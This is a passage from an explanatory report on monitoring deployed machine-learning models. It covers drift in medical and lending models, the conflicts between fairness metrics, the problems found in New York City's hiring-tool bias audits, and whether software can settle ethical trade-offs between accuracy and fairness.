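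One alternative is to compare a model's results with a substitute for the correct answer. Nirujan and colleagues describe Assess-AI, a monitoring registry for medical imaging in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and compares them with the imaging model's results. Clinical administrators can then investigate disagreements. The language model can also extract diagnoses incorrectly, so the monitoring itself needs checking.

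Assess-AI also depends on radiologists continuing to write reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers what would happen in the United Kingdom if AI reported normal X-rays alone. The usual audits look for discrepancies between readings, which is no longer possible once radiologists leave the process. The paper suggests that radiologists could report a random sample of the images that the AI called normal, because staff report too few problems with medical devices for incident reports to be enough.

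This matters for replacing human oversight more generally, because part of the evidence that an automated system works comes from people doing the same task, and removing all of them removes that evidence. This is less of a problem for the bank, because borrowers repay or default whether or not a loan officer is involved. A hospital may have to keep paying for some human readings to find out whether it still needs the rest.

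### Medical models after release

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds in that time. One system predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUROC was 0.82 before release, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. AUROC is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen patient who needs intensive care above one who does not. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen almost no sign of a problem in the first six months.

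Meanwhile the risk estimates became too extreme, with high risks estimated too high and low risks too low. Kopanitsa measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the estimates are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. The slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. This is a safety problem because staff act when a patient's estimated risk crosses a threshold, so a model can still rank patients well but send the wrong number of them for review.

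The decline had little association with changes in patients' demographics and a much stronger one with missing inputs, particularly recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. A PSI on patients' ages would probably have missed the problem. A count of empty fields could have given a warning without waiting for the correct answers, which took one to three days for the intensive-care model and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic one.

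The pattern did not hold for every model. For one that used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 while the slope fell only from 1.03 to 0.89. Kopanitsa used past records from one organisation, so the study shows which signals were available but not whether staff would have noticed or acted on them. The associations also do not prove that missing inputs caused the decline.

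Monitoring can catch faults while algorithms are in use, as it did at the Mayo Clinic. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinic's monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email and a control chart showed that runs of two algorithms had dropped to zero. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), such organised monitoring is far from standard in radiology, and hospitals often rely on informal feedback, audits after the fact and incident reports.

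One of these algorithms maps nerve pathways in the brain. The scanner technologists told the team that the description of a scan series had changed, so the software no longer recognised the images it was supposed to process. Support staff ran the algorithm on request until the team fixed the routing. The other algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, had lost access to its images after changes to the technical systems. The clinic retired this algorithm because a different model was already available. The signal was the same in both cases, and the team found each cause by asking colleagues.

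Run counts can't show when an algorithm runs normally but outlines the wrong part of the body. Cook and colleagues say that a person has to catch such errors, often a staff member who reports the fault.

Sometimes the people who use a model are the first to notice a problem. The University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

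A program could easily have counted those alerts, but the count could not show whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Pausing the alerts still made sense, because even correct alerts can do harm when nurses have no time to respond.

It would be a mistake to conclude that hospitals can rely on nurses to notice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that by the time clinicians detect a decline, it may already have caused significant harm. It also points out that a good average can hide a decline in one group of patients, which is hard for any individual nurse or doctor to see. (Monitoring tools can track fairness metrics over time for a similar reason.)

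### From an alert to a cause

A drift alert shows that a number has crossed a threshold. The engineer who receives it needs to know whether the cause is a broken data feed, a change in the applicants or a new advertising campaign by the bank. One practitioner, describing the measures their team watched, told Leest and colleagues, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down."

Much of the resulting alert fatigue comes from testing many inputs. If the bank tests 200 inputs every day at the 5% significance level, it should expect about ten alerts a day even when nothing has changed. Nirujan and colleagues warn that after enough alerts that reveal no problem, teams may ignore the monitoring or switch it off. They draw on work by Leest's team, so the two sources are not independent evidence.

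*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Those alerts concerned patients rather than model drift, and the figure reflects workload as well as fatigue and the model's errors, but engineers face a similar temptation to ignore drift alerts.

One team in the focus groups treats a shift as important only if several measures change together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. This removes many false alarms but misses faults that affect only one measure.

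Finding the cause is usually slower. Teams in only two of the seven sessions had a map of how data moved through their systems. One of them used it to find the filter that had reduced its sample size, and said the cause was obvious. A team without such a map spent about two weeks tracing a fault to a configuration change. Lineage records could shorten this work by showing, for example, that a configuration changed the day before an alert. But one practitioner said their team tracked versions without automatically matching them to changes in the data. It seems software could take over this matching fairly soon.

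Nirujan and colleagues propose a method, also from Leest's team, that maps the causal links between the parts of a system and its environment, then estimates how much each contributed to a shift. None of the teams in the focus groups used such maps in production.

For now, people often supply the context that monitoring tools lack. Analysts know about a supply problem or a public holiday, and business staff notice results that make no sense. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner said. This reliance on people may partly reflect immature tools rather than a permanent limit, since four of the seven sessions involved teams at an early stage of monitoring. Teams can easily connect a monitor to a calendar of holidays and marketing campaigns, but it is harder to account for an event that nobody expected to matter.

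Responding automatically to an alert without knowing its cause can make things worse. One team described how its model adapted to a temporary event by retraining on data from it, then performed worse when the event ended. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends investigating the cause first and treating retraining as one option. It still treats decline as a serious concern, citing research by Vela and colleagues that found deterioration over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. However, it cautions against reading this figure as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate.

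### How well researchers have tested the tools

The review by Naveed and colleagues gives the clearest picture of how people and software now divide the work of monitoring. Drift tests and the alerts that follow are mostly automatic, but people still choose most of the measures and do much of the investigation. The most common difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources, was locating a fault among connected components. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came up in 30. No source described monitoring a whole system, from incoming data to the effect on the business.

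There is little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live use. Most of the 45 were vendors' websites. Some vendors mentioned large numbers of customers, but customer numbers don't measure how well a product catches faults.

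Nirujan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They searched six research databases for work on putting responsible-AI principles into practice in machine-learning operations and found 2,590 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 455 studies in full and kept 29. They added 11 by following citations and four from the programmes of 2026 conferences, for a total of 44. They included only studies that offered something practical, such as a tool or process, rather than just discussing principles.

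One of the 44 studies reported that a phishing-detection system identified drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second, far more than a person could monitor. But few of the studies covered long-term use, when data feeds break, staff leave and alerts pile up. A short experiment can establish that a test detects drift, but not whether anyone still reads the alerts two years later.

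Many of the studies acknowledged that people should review what the tools find, but fewer explained who should be responsible or how the reviewers' decisions should feed back into the system. Few evaluated how well people and tools performed together in real operations. A bank deciding whether to cut its monitoring team from ten people to two will therefore find little research on what the smaller team would miss.

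## What bias detection measures and what it leaves to be decided

Bias detection compares a model's results across groups of people, whereas drift detection compares a model with its own past. Bias detection software is simpler because it mostly counts decisions and calculates rates. But it could reasonably count several different things, and these often lead to different conclusions about whether the same model is biased.

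### The approval ratio and the four-fifths rule

The simplest fairness metric is the approval ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, the lowest value that passes the US four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact on the group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule only a rule of thumb, and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

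The result of a bias test depends on which outcome the software counts. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, but the ratio of refusal rates (2% and 5%) is 0.4.

The 0.8 figure comes from federal guidelines that four agencies adopted in 1978 and the US government is now withdrawing. In a 9 June opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its own rules at the end of July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026). According to the National Law Review (2026), the EEOC expected to take final action in November to rescind its interpretive rules, effective January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*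 (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring anyway, because they would still be liable for practices that disproportionately harm a protected group.

A release check that requires a ratio of at least 0.8 would keep blocking models through all of this until someone decided whether the threshold still made sense. The bank in the loan example had already applied the threshold to lending, although it began in hiring.

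### Equal error rates and equal precision

The approval ratio ignores whether the decisions were right. Two other kinds of metric take this into account.

A model has equal error rates when its miss rate and its false alarm rate are each the same in every group. If the loan model flags people it predicts will default, and the bank refuses everyone flagged, the false alarm rate is the share of good borrowers the bank refuses. A good borrower would want that share to be no higher in her group than in any other.

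Precision is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly. Equal precision means a flag is equally reliable whichever group the applicant belongs to. Without it, a loan officer would have a reason to treat flagged applicants from different groups differently.

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 people would default, and in group B, 20 would. The model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups.

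In group A, the model catches 40 of the 50 defaulters. Those 40 are 80% of the people it flags, so it also wrongly flags 10 of the 50 who would have repaid, a false alarm rate of 0.20. In group B, the model catches 16 of the 20 defaulters and flags 20 people in all, so it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 who would have repaid, a false alarm rate of 0.05.

The model treats the two groups identically by two measures, but a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in the other group. The model flags 50% of group A and 20% of the other group, a ratio of 0.4. It approves 50% of group A and 80% of the other group, a ratio of about 0.63. Both ratios fail the four-fifths rule.

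*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a formula that links four quantities in a group of N people: the share who would default (the base rate, p), the miss rate (FNR), the precision (PPV) and the false alarm rate (FPR).

1. The model rightly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N people.
2. For every person it rightly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV others. At a precision of 0.8, that is one wrong flag for every four right ones.
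3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who would have repaid gives the false alarm rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the base rate varies between the groups, so it accounts for the whole difference.

The bank could equalise something else instead, at a price:

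| What the bank equalises | Precision (A / B) | Miss rate (A / B) | False alarm rate (A / B) | People refused (A / B) | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 50 / 20 | 0.63 |
| Both error rates | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 50 / 32 | 0.74 |
| Refusals, with perfect knowledge of who would default | 1.00 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.19 | 35 / 35 | 1.00 |

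With equal error rates, half the people the bank refuses in group B would have repaid. In the last row, the model predicts every default correctly, but to refuse 35 people in each group, the bank still has to lend to 15 people in group A who will default and refuse 15 in group B who would repay.

### When the metrics must conflict

Chouldechova's result follows from the formula. If the base rates differ and precision is equal, the miss rates and false alarm rates cannot both be equal. (A model that never raises a false alarm escapes, because 1 − PPV is then zero.)

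She applied this to COMPAS, the risk score that the Wisconsin court allowed in *Loomis*. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied that its precision was equal for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. With those base rates, a score with equal precision and equal miss rates would have a false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. A considerable gap remained even at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who had blamed the gap on ProPublica's cut-off for the high-risk label.

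She also calculated how the gap could affect sentencing. If judges gave everyone labeled high-risk a sentence two years longer than everyone else's, the average sentences of people who would not reoffend would differ between the two groups by two years multiplied by the difference in false alarm rates. With the loan example's rates of 0.20 and 0.05, the difference would be 3.6 months.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions:

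- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group to whom the model gives a 30% risk, 30% should default, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who would default should have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups.

A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so replacing the software with a panel of loan officers would not remove the conflict. The officers may not notice it, though, if they never calculate their error rates.

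Exact equality is not always necessary, since metrics that are nearly equal may be fair enough. With base rates of 20% and 22%, and the same precision and miss rate as before, the false alarm rates would be 0.050 and 0.056, a gap few people would worry about. A very accurate model also narrows the gap. If precision were 0.98 and the miss rate 0.02, groups A and B would have false alarm rates of 0.020 and 0.005, a gap of 1.5 percentage points instead of 15.

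Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Software can calculate how close a given model comes to meeting them.

Whether that is close enough is harder to say, because "close" has more than one meaning. Under the more accurate model, a good borrower in group A is still four times as likely to be refused as one in the other group, although the refusal rate for good borrowers in group A has fallen from 20% to 2%. The ratio of flagging rates does not improve at all. The share of each group flagged equals p × (1 − FNR) / PPV, so when the groups have equal precision and miss rates, the ratio of their flagging rates equals the ratio of their base rates, 0.4, however accurate the model becomes.

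None of this shows which metric is best. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### What a detector needs first

New York City has an unusually detailed public record of how bias is measured in practice. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor must calculate approval ratios, which the law calls impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions.

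The calculation is easy enough for a spreadsheet. The trouble starts with the inputs.

**Group labels.** Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, but 20 more applicants gave no sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45/120 and the ratio 0.75. If it selected them all, the rate would be 65/120 and the ratio 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary figures, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups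 as the rest, the figure was 28%.

The categories may need replacing. Local Law 144 takes them from a workforce form that employers file with the EEOC, and in July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form.

Comparing groups' approval rates requires large enough samples. Suppose two groups have the same true approval rate of 50%, but one has only ten applicants. There is about a one in six chance that three or fewer of the ten will be approved, which would put the ratio of that group's rate to the other's at 0.6 or lower. With 1,000 applicants, chance would almost never push the ratio below 0.8. Local Law 144 lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless ratios, but it frequently left Native Hawaiian or Native American applicants out of audits.

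Where real data are too scarce, the law allows test data, which 16% of the reports used. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Another used test data in which every group had an identical selection rate. Neither audit's results have a clear connection to how the tool treats real applicants.

The approval ratio is appealing largely because it can be calculated without knowing the correct outcomes. Error rates and precision require those outcomes, and a bank has none for the applicants it refused. Even a recorded outcome may measure the wrong thing. Recidivism data usually record new arrests, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, and an arrest is not the same as a crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily, the recorded outcomes will include that difference, and a model could have equal error rates when measured against them but still be unfair.

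Local Law 144 calculates the impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors interpreted the definition differently. For tools that produce scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, groups with equal shares above the median could still be interviewed at very different rates. Audits can also pool data from several employers, so a company's published figures may include little or no data about its own hiring.

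The rules also leave open whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, as Cen and Alur (2024) found in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A tool could pass an audit while recruiters who read its scores reject one group more often, or recruiters could correct for a bias in its scores.

Someone must also decide how large a disparity should trigger an alert. A low threshold sends human reviewers too many sound decisions, and a high one misses harm. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that examines individual decisions for bias instead of comparing group totals. In its tests, a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, so the paper recommends setting a new threshold for each deployment, using a sample of cases that somebody has already labelled.

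### Intersecting groups

A model can pass bias tests for sex and for race but still fail one for the two combined. Suppose a bank has 50 applicants in each of four groups and approves 20 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 20 Black women. Men and women both have an approval rate of 50%, as do Black and white applicants, so both ratios are 1. But Black women are approved at a rate of 40% and Black men at 60%, a ratio of 0.67.

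The New York audits suggest that the breakdown matters in practice. 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8, and all of those low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. An audit limited to sex would therefore have found no ratio below 0.8 for any tool in the collection.

Software can examine every combination of attributes far more easily than a person can. But each added attribute divides the applicants into smaller groups, where chance has more effect, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. Five attributes with three categories each make 243 groups. Disparities across combined attributes are also harder to correct. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that they could not get satisfactory fairness metrics for gender and nationality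 together from the AI Fairness 360 toolkit.

The law fixes which attributes count, and nearly all the auditors stopped there. The audits therefore reveal almost nothing about age or disability.

### Language models and agents

Fairness metrics were designed for models that output a decision or a score. A language model outputs text, and it might send one refused applicant advice on how to appeal and another just two curt lines. To measure this difference, someone has to decide what matters in a letter, such as its tone, its length or whether it mentions the appeal, and then score thousands of letters on those features. Another language model often does the scoring, and it may have its own biases.

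Researchers usually test for such differences by changing a detail that should not matter. The benchmark *AgentFairBench* (2026) gives language-model agents made-up profiles whose names suggest different groups. If the decision changes when only the name does, the name caused the change, which is better evidence of how the model decides than an approval ratio. The benchmark also compares scores, because two applicants can both be approved even if one scored lower. This matters especially in lending, where the bank's agent could approve everyone but charge one group more interest, and the approval ratio would still be 1.

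Another of its measures concerns whether an agent asks for more evidence from some people than from others before it decides. Current hiring audits don't look for this. At the bank, if an agent asked one group for an extra payslip, some of them might give up, and they would never appear among the refusals.

*AgentFairBench* is a screen to use before release, not a compliance audit, which would need a company's real applicants. It can detect whether asking the model to deliberate changes the disparity. But because each test calls the model only once, it can't locate the biased step in a long series of actions, which the bank would need to know to repair its agent.

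Audits may also cover too few settings. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, while stereotyping in mundane conversations can also do harm. The paper samples everyday activities systematically, then examines whether the size of a disparity matches what people consider most important. The same question applies to any monitoring tool that sorts its alerts by size, because a large gap in restaurant suggestions may matter less than a small one in medical advice.

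### Reviews of the tools themselves

Kaye and Dixon wrote the best-known review of these tools, *Risky Analysis* (2023), for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. They sampled tools that governments and international bodies publish or promote, and compared the tools' measures with research from 2017 to 2023 on fairness and explanation methods. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that the research had shown to be problematic, for example because people used them outside the setting they were made for. At least 12 items in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools did the same.

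The sample contained only 18 tools, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, so the 38% figure represents about seven tools and is less precise than it sounds. Many of the 18 were guidance documents or questionnaires, and a mention alone was enough to count. The review therefore doesn't show that 38% of bias-detection software gives wrong answers. Kaye and Dixon also found no consistent standard for checking such tools before publication, so official endorsement is a poor guide to quality. VentureBeat adds that some of the tools came from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build many of the systems the tools measure.

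The World Privacy Forum's web page *AI Governance Tools* describes officials in Chile who had a template for buying AI responsibly but were unsure how to weigh a supplier's price against discriminatory effects. A fairness metric can help measure those effects, but officials still have to decide how much they matter relative to price.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) covers 390 audit tools, collected between August 2022 and September 2023, and sorts them by the audit stage each one serves. It also draws on 27 interviews with 35 people at 24 organisations who do or support audits. Many of the tools evaluate systems or manage standards. Far fewer help auditors discover harms (45 of the 390), communicate results or press for changes. Auditors struggled to get good data and often built their own software. The collection is mostly Western and in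 English, and it predates most AI agents.

Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 auditors, which found that 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360 but only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. Two auditors using the same software could therefore examine the same model and report different things.

In his doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) asked whether people without training in data science could find bias using software that builds models automatically. He tested eight such products on hiring data, four with a graphical interface and four that require code. He measured the fairness of the resulting models and worked through each product as a business user would. Most showed a final metric without explaining what caused the disparity, and few let users compare the trade-off between fairness and performance. Narayanan concludes that the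 products leave noticing and correcting bias to the users least equipped to do it. A human resources manager might see a ratio of 0.75 and not know whether to change the data, change the threshold, or abandon the model.

### What happened when a city required audits

Local Law 144 requires employers to measure bias but sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that an employer who finds a disparity has no further duty under this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

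Few employers published audit reports or the required notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Later, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. It applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules define this as relying on the tool alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a person. An employer can avoid an audit by saying that a recruiter makes the real decision, even if the recruiter rarely disagrees with the tool.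 Employers with poor results have the most reason to say this, so the published ratios are probably better than those for hiring tools as a whole.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective system of auditing, partly because it left key terms unclear. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) met similar problems when they built a program to produce the required audits at Eticas, an auditing company that sells such software. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* reports difficulties including the reliability of the data, which groups the law covers and the ratios themselves. Eticas would benefit from stricter laws, but its account agrees with that of Gerchick and colleagues.

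Some companies claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

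Officials did not do much better at checking the audits. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to a summary by DLA Piper. The responsible agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the agency's overall enforcement as increasingly aggressive.

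Software could do much of this checking. The law requires each published summary to state when the employer first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits. They recommend a standard, machine-readable format and a central public collection, which would let a program find every such omission in seconds. It would be harder for a program to detect an audit that had every field filled in correctly but was based on random scores.

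## Whether software can settle ethical limits and trade-offs

A bank with reliable figures for accuracy and fairness still has to find out which models are available and how each performs, choose one, and have the authority to make that choice for the people it affects. Software is very good at finding the options. Experiments can partly settle whether it can also choose well, but a program that always chose well might still lack the authority to choose.

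### Three loan models

Suppose the bank's developers produce three candidates. The approval gap is the difference between men's and women's approval rates, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20 points |
| B | 88% | 8 points |
| C | 87% | 12 points |

A program can discard C, because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. This requires no ethical judgement beyond the view that accuracy is good and gaps are bad. With thousands of candidates, such a search would save the bank a lot of work. But the result depends on the list of criteria. If the bank also cares about explaining refusals to applicants, and C is the only model whose refusals it can explain, the program can no longer discard C.

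Choosing between A and B is harder. A is 2 points more accurate, but its gap is 12 points wider. To compare them, the bank needs a rate of exchange. Let w be the number of points of gap that it would accept for one more point of accuracy. Each model then has a score:

score = w × accuracy − gap

A scores 90w − 20 and B scores 88w − 8, so A scores higher only if w is more than 6, which means one point of accuracy counts for more than six points of gap.

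The test results don't contain w. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, B makes 200 more mistakes than A. If both models approve the same share of men, B also approves 600 more women. Some mistakes are loans to people who will default and others are refusals of people who would have repaid, and someone has to judge how bad each kind is. The bank could put a price on everything by estimating bad debts and lost interest, but that assumes the gap matters only as far as it costs the bank money. Even a constant w is a simplification, since a committee might give up more accuracy to reduce a gap from 20 points to 19 than from 8 to 7.

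Nor can the bank expect better engineering to remove the problem altogether, because some fairness metrics conflict whenever the groups' base rates differ.

### How a threshold makes the choice in advance

Release checks usually use a threshold instead of a rate of exchange. Suppose the bank's rule is to take the most accurate model with a gap of no more than 10 points. Only B qualifies, so the program picks B. If the limit were 25 points, it would pick A. Nobody has to mention w, but whoever sets the limit determines which model the program picks, perhaps before either model is built.

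Thresholds can also encode values that few people would defend. Under the 10-point limit, a model with 99% accuracy and a gap of 10.1 points fails, while one with 88% accuracy and a gap of 9.9 points passes. The bank benefits, though, because a strict limit is harder to negotiate away.

The log will record that A failed the fairness check, which could be read as a fact about A alone, though the result also depends on the 10-point limit. That limit might have come from a vendor's default setting or an engineer's guess, and the credit committee might not know that there was a choice. Software could help correct this if the registry recorded who set each limit and why, and the release check showed which model other limits would have selected. In this case, the check would show that a limit below 8 points leaves the bank with no model, a limit from 8 to just under 20 selects B, and a limit of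 20 or more selects A.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The bank also needs limits for individual decisions, and there is an old argument against leaving these to rules. A rule has clear conditions and consequences, which makes decisions predictable. A standard, such as "lend to people who are likely to repay", leaves room for judgement. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who missed three payments in the past two years. One applicant missed hers while she was unconscious in hospital, but she had the money all along and has paid on time ever since. The rule would still exclude her, even though it is meant to exclude people who are unlikely to repay.

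Green describes the same difficulty in government, drawing on Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats" such as teachers, police officers and social workers. These officials have to treat everyone equally by following set rules, but they also have to respond to individual circumstances. Lipsky called this an "essential paradox", because pursuing either aim means giving up some of the other. Discretion lets officials adapt to situations that rule-makers didn't expect, but it also exposes people to the biases of individual officials.

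Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, describe a student who keeps failing assignments. A teacher who talks to the student might learn that they have an undiagnosed learning disability or look after younger siblings, and extend the deadlines or set a different kind of assessment. A system that applied the same marking standard to everyone would penalise the student for these circumstances.

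Binns (2022) makes a more radical version of the argument in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. His objection applies to predictive models as well as rigid rules. A loan model predicts what an applicant will do from what similar applicants did, so it generalises no matter how many details it takes into account. But Binns also recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and that it can itself create inequities if some people get human judgement and others don't.

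It is unclear how often human decision-makers provide individual justice. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and previous warrants. After they set aside the decisions that no good tree could explain, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the magistrates.

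The decisions they set aside made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a recording error, charges from outside the county that were missing from the data, or details that the magistrate mentioned but that were not in the database. In the last two groups, the magistrate had information that the formula lacked. This supports the argument from unforeseen cases, but it also suggests a remedy, which is to give the software that information.

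### Software that applies standards

Language models make that remedy more realistic. The bank could give a model the hospital's letter, the payment history and the standard itself, and ask it whether refusing this applicant would serve the purpose of the rule. Software that can do this well largely avoids the objection that rules are too rigid.

There is good evidence that language models can weigh a rule's purpose against its wording. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested this in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, using short stories about simple rules. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot violates the purpose but not the wording. They asked 115 people and four models whether each character had broken the rule. Both wording and purpose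 affected the answers of the people and of every model.

The models might have memorised published answers, so the researchers also wrote new stories that were not online when the models were trained. People gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories. The researchers had not predicted this change, but all four models shifted in the same direction. In a later experiment with newer and cheaper models, the typical correlation with people's average judgements was about 0.9, and it persisted when the researchers changed the instructions and the answer scale.

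These stories state each rule's purpose in a sentence, but a bank's lending rule may have several purposes that its managers disagree about. The models' answers also varied less than people's. A high correlation with the average human answer offers little reassurance to someone whose case divides people evenly.

Evidence from a more realistic legal task is harder to interpret. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an exercise that Klerman and Spamann had designed for 61 US federal judges. A passenger was severely injured in a car crash, and the judge had to decide which state's law governed her damages. A court had put her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska would let her recover all of it, but Kansas capped such damages at $250,000. Some judges had to apply a rule that selected the law of the state where the crash happened. Others had to apply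 a standard that selected the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties lived.

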